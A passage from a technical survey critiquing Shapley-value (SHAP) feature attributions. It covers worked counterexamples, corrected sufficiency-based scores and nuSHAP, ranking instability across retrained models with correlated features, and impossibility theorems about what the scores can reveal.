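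| Known features | Possible outputs | Value (their average) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $-\tfrac12, \tfrac32, 1, 1$ | $\tfrac34$ |
| $x_1 = 1$ | $1, 1$ | $1$ |
| $x_2 = 1$ | $\tfrac32, 1$ | $\tfrac54$ |
| Both | $1$ | $1$ |

If $x_1$ comes first, it raises the value from 3/4 to 1. If it comes second, it lowers the value from 5/4 to 1. These contributions of $+\tfrac14$ and $-\tfrac14$ average to 0. The other feature, $x_2$, adds 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it scores 1/4, which is the whole difference between the prediction and the average.

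But for this record the tree returns 1 as soon as it checks $x_1$. Changing $x_2$ alone leaves the output at 1, while changing $x_1$ alone raises it to 3/2.

Using a single baseline instead of an average doesn't prevent this. Létoffé and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 if $x_1 = 1$ and $2x_2$ otherwise. With a baseline of (0, 0), the coalition values for the record (1, 1) are 0 for the empty coalition, 1 for $x_1$ alone, 2 for $x_2$ alone and 1 for both, so $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ scores 1.

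### Relevance as membership of a minimal sufficient set

The authors have a precise test for whether a feature matters to a prediction. A set of features $S$ is sufficient if fixing those features at their values in the record $x$ guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take:

$$z_S = x_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(z) = f(x) \quad \text{for every possible input } z.$$

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any of its features would leave a set that is no longer sufficient. A minimal sufficient set, also called an abductive explanation, can be read as a rule, such as "if $x_1 = 1$, then the output is 1". A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. The definition requires minimal sets because the set of all features is always sufficient, which would make every feature relevant.

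In the tree, $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_1, x_2\}$ are sufficient at (1, 1), but only $\{x_1\}$ is minimal, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is irrelevant for this record. At (0, 1), however, the output of 3/2 depends on both values, so both features are relevant.

A feature's relevance can depend on how close two numerical outputs must be to count as the same. Létoffé and colleagues set this tolerance at 0.5 for the tree, which is a slip. If $x_2 = 1$, the only possible outputs are 1 and 3/2, both within 0.5 of the prediction, so $x_2$ would be sufficient by itself and therefore relevant. Their tables assume a smaller tolerance, and the example works as intended if outputs must be exactly equal.

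### From yes-or-no classifiers to continuous models

Huang and Marques-Silva began the critique in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They had set out to check how closely the SHAP software reproduces exact Shapley values. When they compared the exact values with minimal sufficient sets, they noticed that irrelevant features could have non-zero scores and relevant ones could score zero. They then looked for more cases among small Boolean functions, whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1.

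One such function appears in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023). It has four features:

- If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, the output is 1. If both are 0, the output is 0.
- If only $x_2$ is 1, the output is 1 when $x_3 = 1$ and $x_4 = 1$, and 0 otherwise.
- If only $x_1$ is 1, the output is 1 when $x_3 = 1$ and $x_4 = 0$, and 0 otherwise.

For the record (0, 0, 1, 1), the output is 0 and the minimal sufficient sets are $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_2, x_4\}$. The only irrelevant feature, $x_3$, has a Shapley score of 1/12, while the relevant feature $x_4$ scores 0. The reversal therefore doesn't require unusual output values like those in the regression tree.

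*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) later extended the examples to features with more than two values and classifiers with more than two classes. An overview, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), includes a tree with classes 0, 1, 4 and 7 in which the one relevant feature scores 0 and two irrelevant features score 0.083 and $-0.5$. This example depends on treating class labels as quantities. If the labels are only names, their average has no meaning, and renumbering them would change the scores.

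The overview also includes a model that is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs. People often want this property because it limits how much a small disturbance can alter a prediction. Both features range from 0 to 2, and the output is 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. At (1, 1), the coalition values are the same as in the regression tree, so $x_1$ again scores 0 and $x_2$ scores 1/4. (The overview lists slightly different coalition values, which belong to another member of the same family of models. $x_1$ scores 0 there too.)

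The continuous example is less convincing than the tree because $x_2$ is irrelevant only when $x_1$ is held at exactly 1. If $x_1$ is 0.9, raising $x_2$ from 1 to 2 lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.2. Someone whose measurement of $x_1$ could be slightly off would have good reason to care about $x_2$.

### What "arbitrarily many" failures means

In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva ask how often these failures occur. They answer by proving that, for any number of features above a minimum of two or three, the failures occur for some Boolean functions. They often summarise this by saying that the scores mislead for arbitrarily many models.

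This shows that the failures aren't confined to tiny models, but not how common they are. There are 65,536 Boolean functions of four features and more than four billion of five, so the number of failing functions could grow without limit while their share shrank towards zero. The first paper calls the failures "not at all uncommon" among the functions it searched. But training doesn't pick a model at random from all possible functions, so the share among small functions may be weak evidence about the models people use.

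The regression tree gives a better sense of which failures are fragile. Suppose the output is $c$ when $x_1 = 1$, $c + a$ at (0, 0) and $c + b$ at (0, 1). The scores at (1, 1) are then

$$\phi_1 = -\frac{a + 3b}{8}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{b - a}{8}.$$

The relevant feature scores exactly zero only if $a = -3b$, as in the original tree, where $a = -\tfrac32$ and $b = \tfrac12$. This case is contrived, because almost any change to one of the outputs gives the feature some credit. The irrelevant feature, however, gets credit whenever $a$ and $b$ differ, and its score is larger in absolute value than the relevant feature's whenever $a$ and $b$ have opposite signs and $|a| > |b|$. If $a$ and $b$ are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, symmetric about zero, this reversed ranking occurs in a quarter of all such trees, so it does not require contrived outputs.

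Many violations of the relevance test are also mild. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* includes a function that outputs 1 if $x_1$ is 1 and at least one of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 1. At (0, 0, 1), the output is 0, and $x_1 = 0$ guarantees this, so $x_2$ and $x_3$ are irrelevant. The scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are $-0.417$, $-0.042$ and $0.083$. The two irrelevant features get some credit, but far less than $x_1$. A count of models in which any irrelevant feature has a non-zero score would include both this function and the regression tree.

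### Average contribution and guaranteed output

A defender of SHAP can reply that its scores are meant to measure average contributions relative to a reference value, not relevance. In the regression tree, $x_1$ contributes nothing on average, and $x_2$ gets credit because it matters a great deal when $x_1$ is unknown. These statements are true, but they are not about what guarantees the output.

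Huang and Marques-Silva considered this objection in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*. They accept that the two measures differ but argue that an irrelevant feature should still be given no importance. Any sufficient set that contains one remains sufficient without it, so a rule never needs to mention it. They also prove that an irrelevant feature never belongs to a minimal set of changes that alters the prediction. Such sets define the adversarial examples they consider, which change the prediction by altering as few features as possible.

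The argument from adversarial examples makes relevance easier to understand, but it isn't independent evidence that relevance is the right standard. A feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction. Anyone who doubts the standard could therefore doubt both arguments for the same reason.

Létoffé and colleagues call scores misleading unless the irrelevant features, and only those, score zero. The counterexamples show that Shapley scores can be misleading in that sense, but whether they would mislead a person depends on what the person takes a score to mean. The tree clearly refutes the reading of a zero as "this feature can be ignored for this record". That reading is common, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 paper encouraged it by treating a zero as no contribution. The tree is not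 a problem for someone who wants the average change in the expected output.

Huang and Marques-Silva's stronger point in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* is that the case for Shapley values in explanation is purely axiomatic. Nobody has proved that the scores capture a property that an explanation ought to have. The reply about average contributions describes what the scores calculate, but doesn't give a reason to want that quantity from an explanation.

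Relevance has weaknesses as a measure of importance too. It is all-or-nothing, so a feature that can change the output in one combination of values out of a million is as relevant as one that can change it in half of them. The definition also covers every possible combination, including off-manifold inputs, so a single impossible record with a different output makes a set of features insufficient.

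### Changing the game and keeping the formula

The authors' repair gives a coalition a value of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it does not:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In every order of adding the features, exactly one feature turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. That feature gets all the credit for that order, so a feature's score is the proportion of orders in which it makes the set sufficient. Shapley and Martin Shubik measured voting power the same way in 1954, by counting how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. In the regression tree, $x_1$ always makes the set sufficient, so it scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0.

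These corrected scores are zero for exactly the irrelevant features. If a feature belongs to a minimal sufficient set, it completes the guarantee when it is added after the set's other members and before any other feature. Conversely, if a feature completes the guarantee, some minimal sufficient set among the features present includes it. Adding a feature never undoes a guarantee, so no contribution is negative and contributions cannot cancel.

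For the Boolean function with four features, the two kinds of score are very different:

| Feature | Relevant? | Usual score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | Yes | $-1/8$ | $1/6$ |
| $x_2$ | Yes | $-1/3$ | $2/3$ |
| $x_3$ | No | $1/12$ | $0$ |
| $x_4$ | Yes | $0$ | $1/6$ |

The corrected game is Shapley's glove market with an extra player who owns nothing. Feature $x_2$ is the left glove, and $x_1$ and $x_4$ are right gloves, either of which completes the pair.

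Létoffé and colleagues also tried a simpler change that works with the existing SHAP software. They replaced the model with one that outputs 1 if the original model's prediction is the same as for the record being explained, and 0 otherwise. Across all 112 possible records for six small trees from their earlier case studies, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 records with the original models and for none with the replacements. However, this change can't repair every Boolean classifier. In the four-feature example, it only reverses the signs of the scores, so $x_3$ still gets credit and $x_4$ still gets none.

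The corrected scores get their guarantee by discarding a lot of information. They are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. They also don't reflect how far the output would move once the change exceeds the tolerance. In the linear model of heating costs, if outputs have to match exactly, leaving any of the three features free can change the predicted cost, so only all three together are sufficient. Each feature then scores 1/3, whatever its coefficient. The usual scores of 240, $-60$ and 0 are far more useful there. A wider tolerance might give the features different scores again, but then the scores would depend on the tolerance.

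The corrected scores can also be much harder to compute than the usual ones. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the corrected scores is NP-hard even for some classes of Boolean circuit for which fast algorithms can compute the usual scores exactly, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

### Comparing nuSHAP with SHAP

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) introduced nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected scores. It samples feature orders at random and checks sufficiency against a sample of records instead of every possible input. A set of features counts as sufficient if every sampled record that matches on those features has the same prediction.

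They compared the two programs' rankings on 50 records from each of ten tabular datasets and on 20 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. To make the comparison fair, they gave nuSHAP the same samples that SHAP had generated.

Their measure of agreement was rank-biased overlap, which emphasises the top of each ranking. With their settings, the formula is

$$\sum_{d=1}^{5} \frac{A_d}{2^d},$$

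where $A_d$ is the proportion of features that the two top-$d$ lists share. If both rankings were random, $A_d$ would average $d/n$ for $n$ features, which makes the expected overlap about $1.78/n$. The table compares this chance level with the average overlaps that Marques-Silva and colleagues report. SHAP scores can be negative and nuSHAP scores cannot, so they ranked the SHAP scores both with their signs and by absolute value.

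| Dataset | Model | Features | Overlap, signed | Overlap, absolute | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | Logistic regression | 14 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| corral | Logistic regression | 6 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| iris | Decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | Decision tree | 6 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| connect_4 | Nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spambase | Nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
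| spectf | Nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| clean1 | Boosted trees | 166 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| coil2000 | Boosted trees | 85 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| dna | Boosted trees | 180 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | Neural network | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The results of Marques-Silva and colleagues don't support their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two sets of scores. The average overlap is high for iris and mux6. It is above chance for every dataset except MNIST, and more than ten times chance for spambase. Even for MNIST, the lack of overlap may exaggerate the disagreement. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so two methods could highlight the same pen stroke without sharing any of their top five pixels.

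The formula stops at five places, so two identical rankings score only $1 - 1/2^5$, or about 0.97. This is why the overlap never reaches 1, which they also find surprising. For iris, which has four features, the maximum is about 0.94. The highest overlaps they report for single records include 0.97 for mux6 and 0.94 for iris, so some of the rankings probably agreed completely.

The disagreement is still large for several datasets, including connect_4, spectf and coil2000. The cause is unclear because the type of model changes along with the number of features. The comparison also can't show which ranking is better. Marques-Silva and colleagues take nuSHAP as the standard because it is "guaranteed" not to mislead, but in these experiments that guarantee covers only the sampled records. They acknowledge that explanations based on a sample may not fully match the model. In clean1, which has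 166 features and about 3,900 sampled records, a set of features may count as sufficient only because the sample contains no counterexample.

In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues repeat the claim of essentially no correlation and call for reassessing the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP. The counterexamples justify rechecking any conclusion that a feature was unimportant to a prediction because its score was near zero, or decisive because its score was the largest. But the nuSHAP experiments don't show how many published conclusions would change, because they measure how often two definitions of importance disagree, not how often SHAP misled anyone about a model.

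## Retraining changes which correlated feature ranks first

Two equally accurate models trained on the same data can rank the same two features in opposite orders, even if only the random seed differs. This happens most easily when the features are strongly correlated and about equally useful, because a model can then get their shared information from either one. The Shapley scores may be exactly right for each model, but someone who treats the ranking as a fact about the data, or expects it to stay the same after retraining, can be misled.

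### How the first feature chosen takes the shared signal

A hypothetical lender's model uses income and debt-to-income ratio to predict how reliably applicants will repay. The ratio's sign is reversed, so a higher value of either feature means lower risk. Both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Each has a covariance of 1 with the outcome, so they predict repayment equally well.

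Gradient boosting builds a model in rounds. Each round fits a small decision tree to the errors that remain and adds it to the model. A version that fits a straight line in one feature, instead of a tree, makes the arithmetic simple:

1. In the first round, either feature would reduce the error equally. The seed determines which records the round uses, and suppose this tips the choice towards income. The model is now 1 × income.
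2. The remaining errors are uncorrelated with income. Their covariance with the ratio is only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, because income has already accounted for what the two features share.
3. The second round therefore adds just 0.1 × ratio.

For an applicant one standard deviation above average on both features, the interventional scores are 1 for income and 0.1 for the ratio. If a different seed leads the model to start with the ratio, the scores are swapped. The two models are equally accurate by symmetry, and each captures about 96% of the variance explained by the best linear model, which gives each feature a coefficient of about 0.53. Further rounds would slowly approach that model, but training may stop long before then because so little accuracy is left to gain.

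Boosting usually takes much smaller steps than this. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that the first feature chosen still keeps a slight advantage, which compounds over many trees. The linear example doesn't support this claim. If the first round took only a tenth of the full step, the remaining covariance would be 0.9 for income and 0.91 for the ratio, so the next round would choose the ratio. Trees may behave differently, because one split fits a feature only crudely and later splits on the same feature can refine the fit.

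Their experiments show scores becoming concentrated. In a simulated group of five equally important features with correlation 0.9, the top feature's share of the group's total score grew steadily as a single model gained trees, but stayed flat when they averaged independently trained models with the same total number of trees. Of the main methods they compared, a single model with about 15,000 trees gave the least reproducible feature rankings. This is weaker evidence, because that model also predicted worse than the others and was already the least reproducible when the features were uncorrelated. Some of its instability probably came from overfitting.

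### Faithful, stable and full rankings

The same researchers turned this instability into a theorem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, such as the average size of their SHAP scores. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a larger score.
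- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is full if it places one feature above the other in every pair. (Their word is "complete", which here does not mean efficiency.)

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which is that training can produce models that rank two correlated features $j$ and $k$ in opposite orders. One model, $f$, has $\phi_j(f) > \phi_k(f)$, and another, $f'$, has $\phi_k(f') > \phi_j(f')$.

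Suppose some ranking had all three properties. Because it is full, it places one of the two features above the other, say $j$ above $k$. Because it is stable, it does the same for $f'$. But to be faithful to $f'$, it must place $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction. If the ranking places $k$ above $j$ instead, it cannot be faithful to $f$.

The proof does not rely on Shapley values, so the theorem applies to any importance score. The theorem follows almost directly from its premise, which clearly holds when two features play interchangeable roles in the data, training treats them alike, and their scores are rarely equal. Swapping the features in any model then gives an equally accurate model with their scores exchanged, so either feature is equally likely to rank first.

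Real features are rarely interchangeable. Suppose the difference between two features' scores varies across models with mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If it is roughly normally distributed, the proportion of models that reverse the usual order is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\Delta|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This is 50% when $\Delta = 0$ and about 16% when $|\Delta| = \sigma$. Caraker and colleagues checked the formula on 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. It worked well when the mean difference was at least half a standard deviation. For smaller differences it predicted reversals in 40% of models on average, but they found only 18%. Their description of ranking such pairs as a coin flip is therefore a limiting case.

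Retraining often reverses the ranks of two correlated features only if they are also similarly important. Across 50 boosted models trained on measurements of breast tumour cells, two measures of size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks 48% of the time. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped only 2% of the time. It is less clear how large the difference in importance must be to prevent reversals, because two of the paper's simulations gave conflicting results. At a correlation of 0.9, a difference of 0.2 between the features' true effects eliminated reversals in one simulation but left them at 48% in the other.

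Rankings in the paper's credit data are also more stable than in its introductory example, where income and the debt-to-income ratio each rank first in roughly half of 20 retrainings. In the synthetic credit data, where these features have a correlation of 0.99, their order reversed 8% of the time. In real loan records from Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable.

### How unequal the scores become

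A reversal matters little if the two scores are nearly equal, so it is also important to know how far apart a single model can put them. For boosted trees, *The Attribution Impossibility* gives the ratio of the first-chosen feature's score to the other's as

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The derivation assumes that in a model with $T$ trees, the first feature accounts for $T/(2-\rho^2)$ splits and the other for $(1-\rho^2)\,T/(2-\rho^2)$. It also assumes that a feature's score is proportional to its number of splits. At a correlation of 0.9, 100 trees give the two features about 84 and 16 splits, so the first feature's score is $1/0.19$, or about 5.3, times the other's.

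Both assumptions are doubtful. Under the first, the feature chosen first keeps its full signal in every later tree, but boosting removes what that feature has already explained. Caraker and colleagues counted splits at a correlation of 0.9 and found that the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. For trees of depth ten, the ratio was already 2.2 at a correlation of 0.3, where the formula predicts 1.1, so correlation caused little of that imbalance.

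A single split captures only $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. For single-split trees, multiplying $\rho^2$ by this fraction gives a more accurate ratio, 2.1 at a correlation of 0.9, close to the measured 2.0. As for the second assumption, the score per split varied between features, with a standard deviation of about 35% of the mean for single-split trees and 66% for trees of depth six.

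The formula also assumes that all features in a group are equally correlated and independent of features outside it. Caraker and colleagues call their quantitative results order-of-magnitude predictions. They verified the theorem and the algebra in Lean, a program that checks proofs, but they entered the split counts as axioms. The impossibility theorem doesn't depend on those counts.

They contrast boosting with two other kinds of model. One is the lasso, which gives two features the same coefficient if they are equally related to the outcome in the training data and their correlation is below 1. It drops one only if they differ enough for the given correlation and penalty, though a tiny difference can be enough when the correlation is very high. Their claim that the lasso keeps only one feature from each correlated group, making the ratio infinite at any positive correlation, is therefore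 too strong.

A random forest trains its trees independently, so the first tree's choice doesn't affect the others. Features with interchangeable roles get about the same number of splits, and the ratio approaches 1 as the forest grows. *The Attribution Impossibility* doesn't test either claim. But in the first-mover paper, Caraker and colleagues found that forests gave much more reproducible rankings than single boosted models on the breast-cancer data. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.92 for forests and 0.38 for single boosted models.

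### How often rankings reverse

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how common the problem is. They trained 20 boosted models on each dataset, using different seeds, and examined every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one such pair, three or more of the 20 models ranked the two features in the opposite order from most of the others. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

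The survey had limited statistical power. If 10% of all possible models would reverse a given pair, a sample of 20 has only a 32% chance of containing at least three reversals. The paper's figure of about 60% power applies to a true rate of 15%. Caraker and colleagues conclude that 68% is a conservative lower bound and that the true figure is probably 75–85%.

That conclusion doesn't account for overcounting. A pair with a true reversal rate of only 5% has a 7.5% chance of being counted, and one counted pair is enough to classify a dataset as unstable. With 20 such independent pairs, the chance of counting at least one would be 79%. This may partly explain why datasets with many features were almost always classified as unstable. The unstable pair could also be near the bottom of the ranking, so the survey doesn't support the paper's opening claim that the most important feature changes in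 68% of datasets.

In other studies, the stability of feature rankings varied with the data, the model and the measure of stability. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports average rank correlations between seeds of 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for neural networks on data from elite football. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) used models to predict how medical supplies would be shipped, retraining them 20 times with a different training-test split each time. The overlap between two top-five lists, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list, averaged 0.80 for boosted trees, 0.76 for random forests and 0.38 for a baseline neural network. Across all 47 features, however, logistic regression had the most stable ranking, because the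 tree models ordered their many unimportant features almost arbitrarily.

A new seed changes the model only if training involves randomness. When Caraker and colleagues turned off the random sampling of records and features, all 50 boosted models gave identical rankings. Fixing the seed makes a ranking repeatable, but not robust to changes in the training records. With the seed fixed, training on different random selections of 80% of the records still produced many reversals.

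### Averaging over many models

The proposed remedy is to train many models independently and average each feature's scores across them. If two features are interchangeable and each comes first equally often, their average scores are equal and they tie in the ranking. This makes the ranking more stable but leaves some features unordered. In practice the averages are almost never exactly equal, so ties need a threshold. Caraker and colleagues divide the mean difference between two features' scores by its standard error, $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$ for $M$ models, and treat the order as unreliable if the result is below 1.96. A tie may only mean that too few models were trained to tell the features apart.

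Caraker and colleagues' method, DASH, trains 200 models with varied settings, discards the less accurate ones and averages up to 30 that use the features in different ways. Averaging models that differ only in their random seed often works about as well. On simulated linear data with a feature correlation of 0.9, they found that both methods raised the average rank correlation between runs from 0.958 to about 0.977. On the breast-cancer data, the rank correlation was 0.38 for a single model, 0.86 for seed averaging and 0.93 for DASH.

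Ranking a close pair reliably can require averaging many models. Limiting the chance of a wrong order to 5% takes about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, or roughly 120 for the two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98. Averages of 25 models still reversed this pair 30% of the time. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports no reversals with 50 models, but it drew them from a pool of only 50, so only one average of that size was possible. The paper's formula implies a reversal rate of about 14% for new sets of 50.

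The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but it may not describe the deployed model. Suppose the lender deploys the model in which income ranks first. Averaging its scores with those of its mirror image gives both features 0.55 for the applicant in the example, but their scores in the deployed model are 1 and 0.1. Raising the ratio by one standard deviation would change that model's output by 0.1, not 0.55.

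If the models share the same background data, the additivity axiom implies that the average of their signed SHAP scores is exactly the SHAP score of a model that averages their predictions. The averaged scores are faithful to that combined model, but if a lender deploys just one of the models, they generally don't add up to its prediction.

Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that averaging changes what is explained. They suggest that people who need to debug a deployed model report that model's own scores, with a warning about instability. This seems right, and the model's own scores also suit an auditor or a refused applicant who wants to know how a particular decision was made. Averaging suits a scientist looking for useful predictors, or a developer who wants to know which features will probably matter after the next retraining.

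Using conditional scores also reduces the difference between seeds. In the credit example, the conditional scores are about 0.60 for income and 0.51 for the ratio with one seed, and the reverse with the other. The ranking still reverses, so the theorem holds, but the scores barely change. The usual drawback is that conditional scores credit a feature for information that the model takes from another feature. Caraker and colleagues say that conditional SHAP doesn't solve the problem for features with equal effects. This is true of the ranking, but their experiments used the SHAP software's interventional mode, so they didn't test how much conditional scores would change.

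### Repeated runs on one fixed model

Scores can also vary when the model and the record stay the same. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, call this explanation multiplicity and compare it with the variation caused by retraining. Three sources of variation are involved:

| What changes between runs | Why the scores differ | What reduces the variation |
|---|---|---|
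| The trained model | The models use the features differently | Keeping one model, or averaging over many |
| The background sample | Each sample defines a slightly different value function | A larger sample, or the same one every time |
| The sampled coalitions | The method only approximates the Shapley values of a given game | More coalitions, or an exact method such as TreeSHAP |

Differences in training can change Shapley scores without any error in the calculation, because each model defines its own game and each set of scores can be exactly correct for its game. To support this view, Balfaqih and Arief replaced each model's five highest-scoring features with their average values. Predicted probabilities changed by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 for randomly chosen features. They conclude that the disagreements between their models' rankings reflected real differences.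 The test shows that the scores identified influential features, but it can't confirm the order within the top five.

Variation due to the background sample counts as error if the sample is meant to represent a larger group. A sample of 100 people gives only an estimate of the scores for comparing an applicant with everyone in the training data, but the scores can be exact if the intended comparison is with those 100 people. Only sampling coalitions produces numerical error in both cases.

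Hwang and colleagues' clearest example uses Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting serious loan delinquency. Its ten features form 1,024 coalitions, few enough for KernelSHAP to include them all. The researchers explained one fixed neural network's predictions five times, each time with a different random background sample of 100 training records. The top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs for the same applicant. The scores moved only slightly, which suggests that many of the leading features were nearly tied.

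The sources of variation are harder to separate in the German Credit data, which have 16 features and therefore 65,536 coalitions. KernelSHAP sampled at most 1,024 of these, and the seed setting for the sampling didn't work, so some of the variation attributed to the background may have come from the choice of coalitions.

Whether retraining or repeated explanation causes more variation seems to depend partly on the size of the dataset. Hwang and colleagues generally found that retraining caused more on datasets with fewer than 1,000 records and less on those with about 45,000. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports a similar result for small datasets, using breast-cancer data with 569 records. Retraining one neural network made 87% of feature pairs unstable, while changing the background sample made 11% unstable with 50 records in the sample and 4% with 200.

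Hwang and colleagues also summarised the training data by 100 cluster centres and used these as the background, which made repeated runs much more alike. But for a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features then differed from those obtained with the full training data by more than a set threshold in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples.

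## Asking what would happen if a feature changed

Even when computed exactly for a single fixed model, a Shapley score doesn't show what would happen if a feature changed. Raising a feature with a positive score may not raise the output, and the model may still use a feature with a zero score, although people often assume otherwise. For flexible models, no rule that predicts the effect of a change from the scores alone is guaranteed to do better than guessing. Running the model on the changed record shows the effect directly, although searching through many possible changes can take a lot of computation.

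The first reading appears in published work. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* says that a positive attribution "means that the feature generally increases the output of the model". *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) includes a prompt for an evaluator to use SHAP values to predict whether changing certain features would move a prediction up or down by more than 5%.

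### A positive score at the top of a curve

Kumar and colleagues give a counterexample with one feature, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $X$ is standard normal. The average of $(X-1)^2$ is 2, so the average prediction is 0. By efficiency, the only feature gets the whole difference between the prediction and this average, so its score is $f(x)$. At $x = 1$ the score is $+2$, but $f$ is at its maximum, so any change to $x$ lowers the output.

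Other records for the same model show more ways to go wrong:

| $x$ | Score | Slope of the output at $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | $-2$ | $4$ |
| $0$ | $1$ | $2$ |
| $1$ | $2$ | $0$ |
| $2$ | $1$ | $-2$ |
| $2.41$ | $0$ | $-2.83$ |

The records at 0 and 2 have the same score, but a small increase in $x$ raises the output at one and lowers it at the other. At 2.41 the score is zero even though the output is falling steeply. The score and the slope have different signs for 49% of records in the whole population.

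The sign of a Shapley score can mislead even in a linear model. In the heating example, a home with an insulation rating of 3, where the average is 5, gets a score of $-30 \times (3-5) = +60$ for insulation. The score is positive because the home's predicted heating cost is higher than it would be with average insulation, but raising the rating would still lower that cost.

*Dimensions of Power* states a related principle called counterfactuality, under which a score's sign must match the change in value when the feature joins all the others. Shapley values can violate this principle. In the regression tree whose only relevant feature scored zero, adding that feature after the others lowered the value by 1/4. Satisfying the principle also isn't enough to predict the effect of a small change. The quadratic model satisfies it at every record, but the principle concerns removing the feature,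 which means averaging over the whole population, not moving $x$ slightly up or down.

### When scores are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove a general result about methods that satisfy two conditions. The first is efficiency, so the scores add up to the prediction minus the average over the background data. The second is linearity over additive models. If a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, then each feature must get the score it would have if its own function were the whole model. Together, the conditions determine every score in an additive model:

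$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)].$$

Interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy these conditions.

The theorem is about someone who sees the scores and wants to answer a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether a small increase in income would raise the output. A test is any rule, possibly randomized, that turns the scores into an answer. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability that it returns yes across all models for which yes is correct. Its specificity is the lowest probability that it returns no across all models for which no is correct.

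A coin that lands on yes with probability $q$ has sensitivity $q$ and specificity $1-q$, whatever the model. The theorem shows that no test based on the scores can do better than this:

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

This requires the class of possible models to include additive models in which each feature's function is piecewise linear, with enough pieces to behave differently near the record and farther from it. Small neural networks can represent such functions, but linear models can't. The background data must also include values outside the region the question is about.

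### Same scores, opposite behaviour

A one-feature example shows how the proof works. Suppose the feature $x$ is standard normal, the record is at $x = 0$, and the question is whether a small increase in $x$ raises the output. When $x$ is between $-1$ and $1$, model A returns $x$ and model B returns $-x$, so the answer is yes for A and no for B. Outside that range, both models return the constant $c$.

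Both models return 0 at the record. By symmetry, the values between $-1$ and 1 add nothing to the average prediction. About 31.7% of the population lies outside this range, so the average prediction is $0.317c$ and the score is $-0.317c$ for both models. Setting $c$ to about $-3.15$ gives both a score of $+1$, and setting it to 3.15 gives both a score of $-1$. Any other score is possible too. (Short, steep ramps at $-1$ and 1 would make the models continuous, with a small adjustment to $c$.)

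A test that uses only the score returns yes with the same probability $p$ for both models. Yes is correct for A and no is correct for B, so the test's sensitivity is at most $p$ and its specificity is at most $1-p$. With several features, linearity over additive models allows the same construction for each feature separately, so using all the scores doesn't raise these limits.

The theorem covers interventional SHAP, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* leaves the conditional version to future work. But the two versions give the same scores when features are independent, so conditional SHAP can fail in the same way.

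### What the theorem does not show

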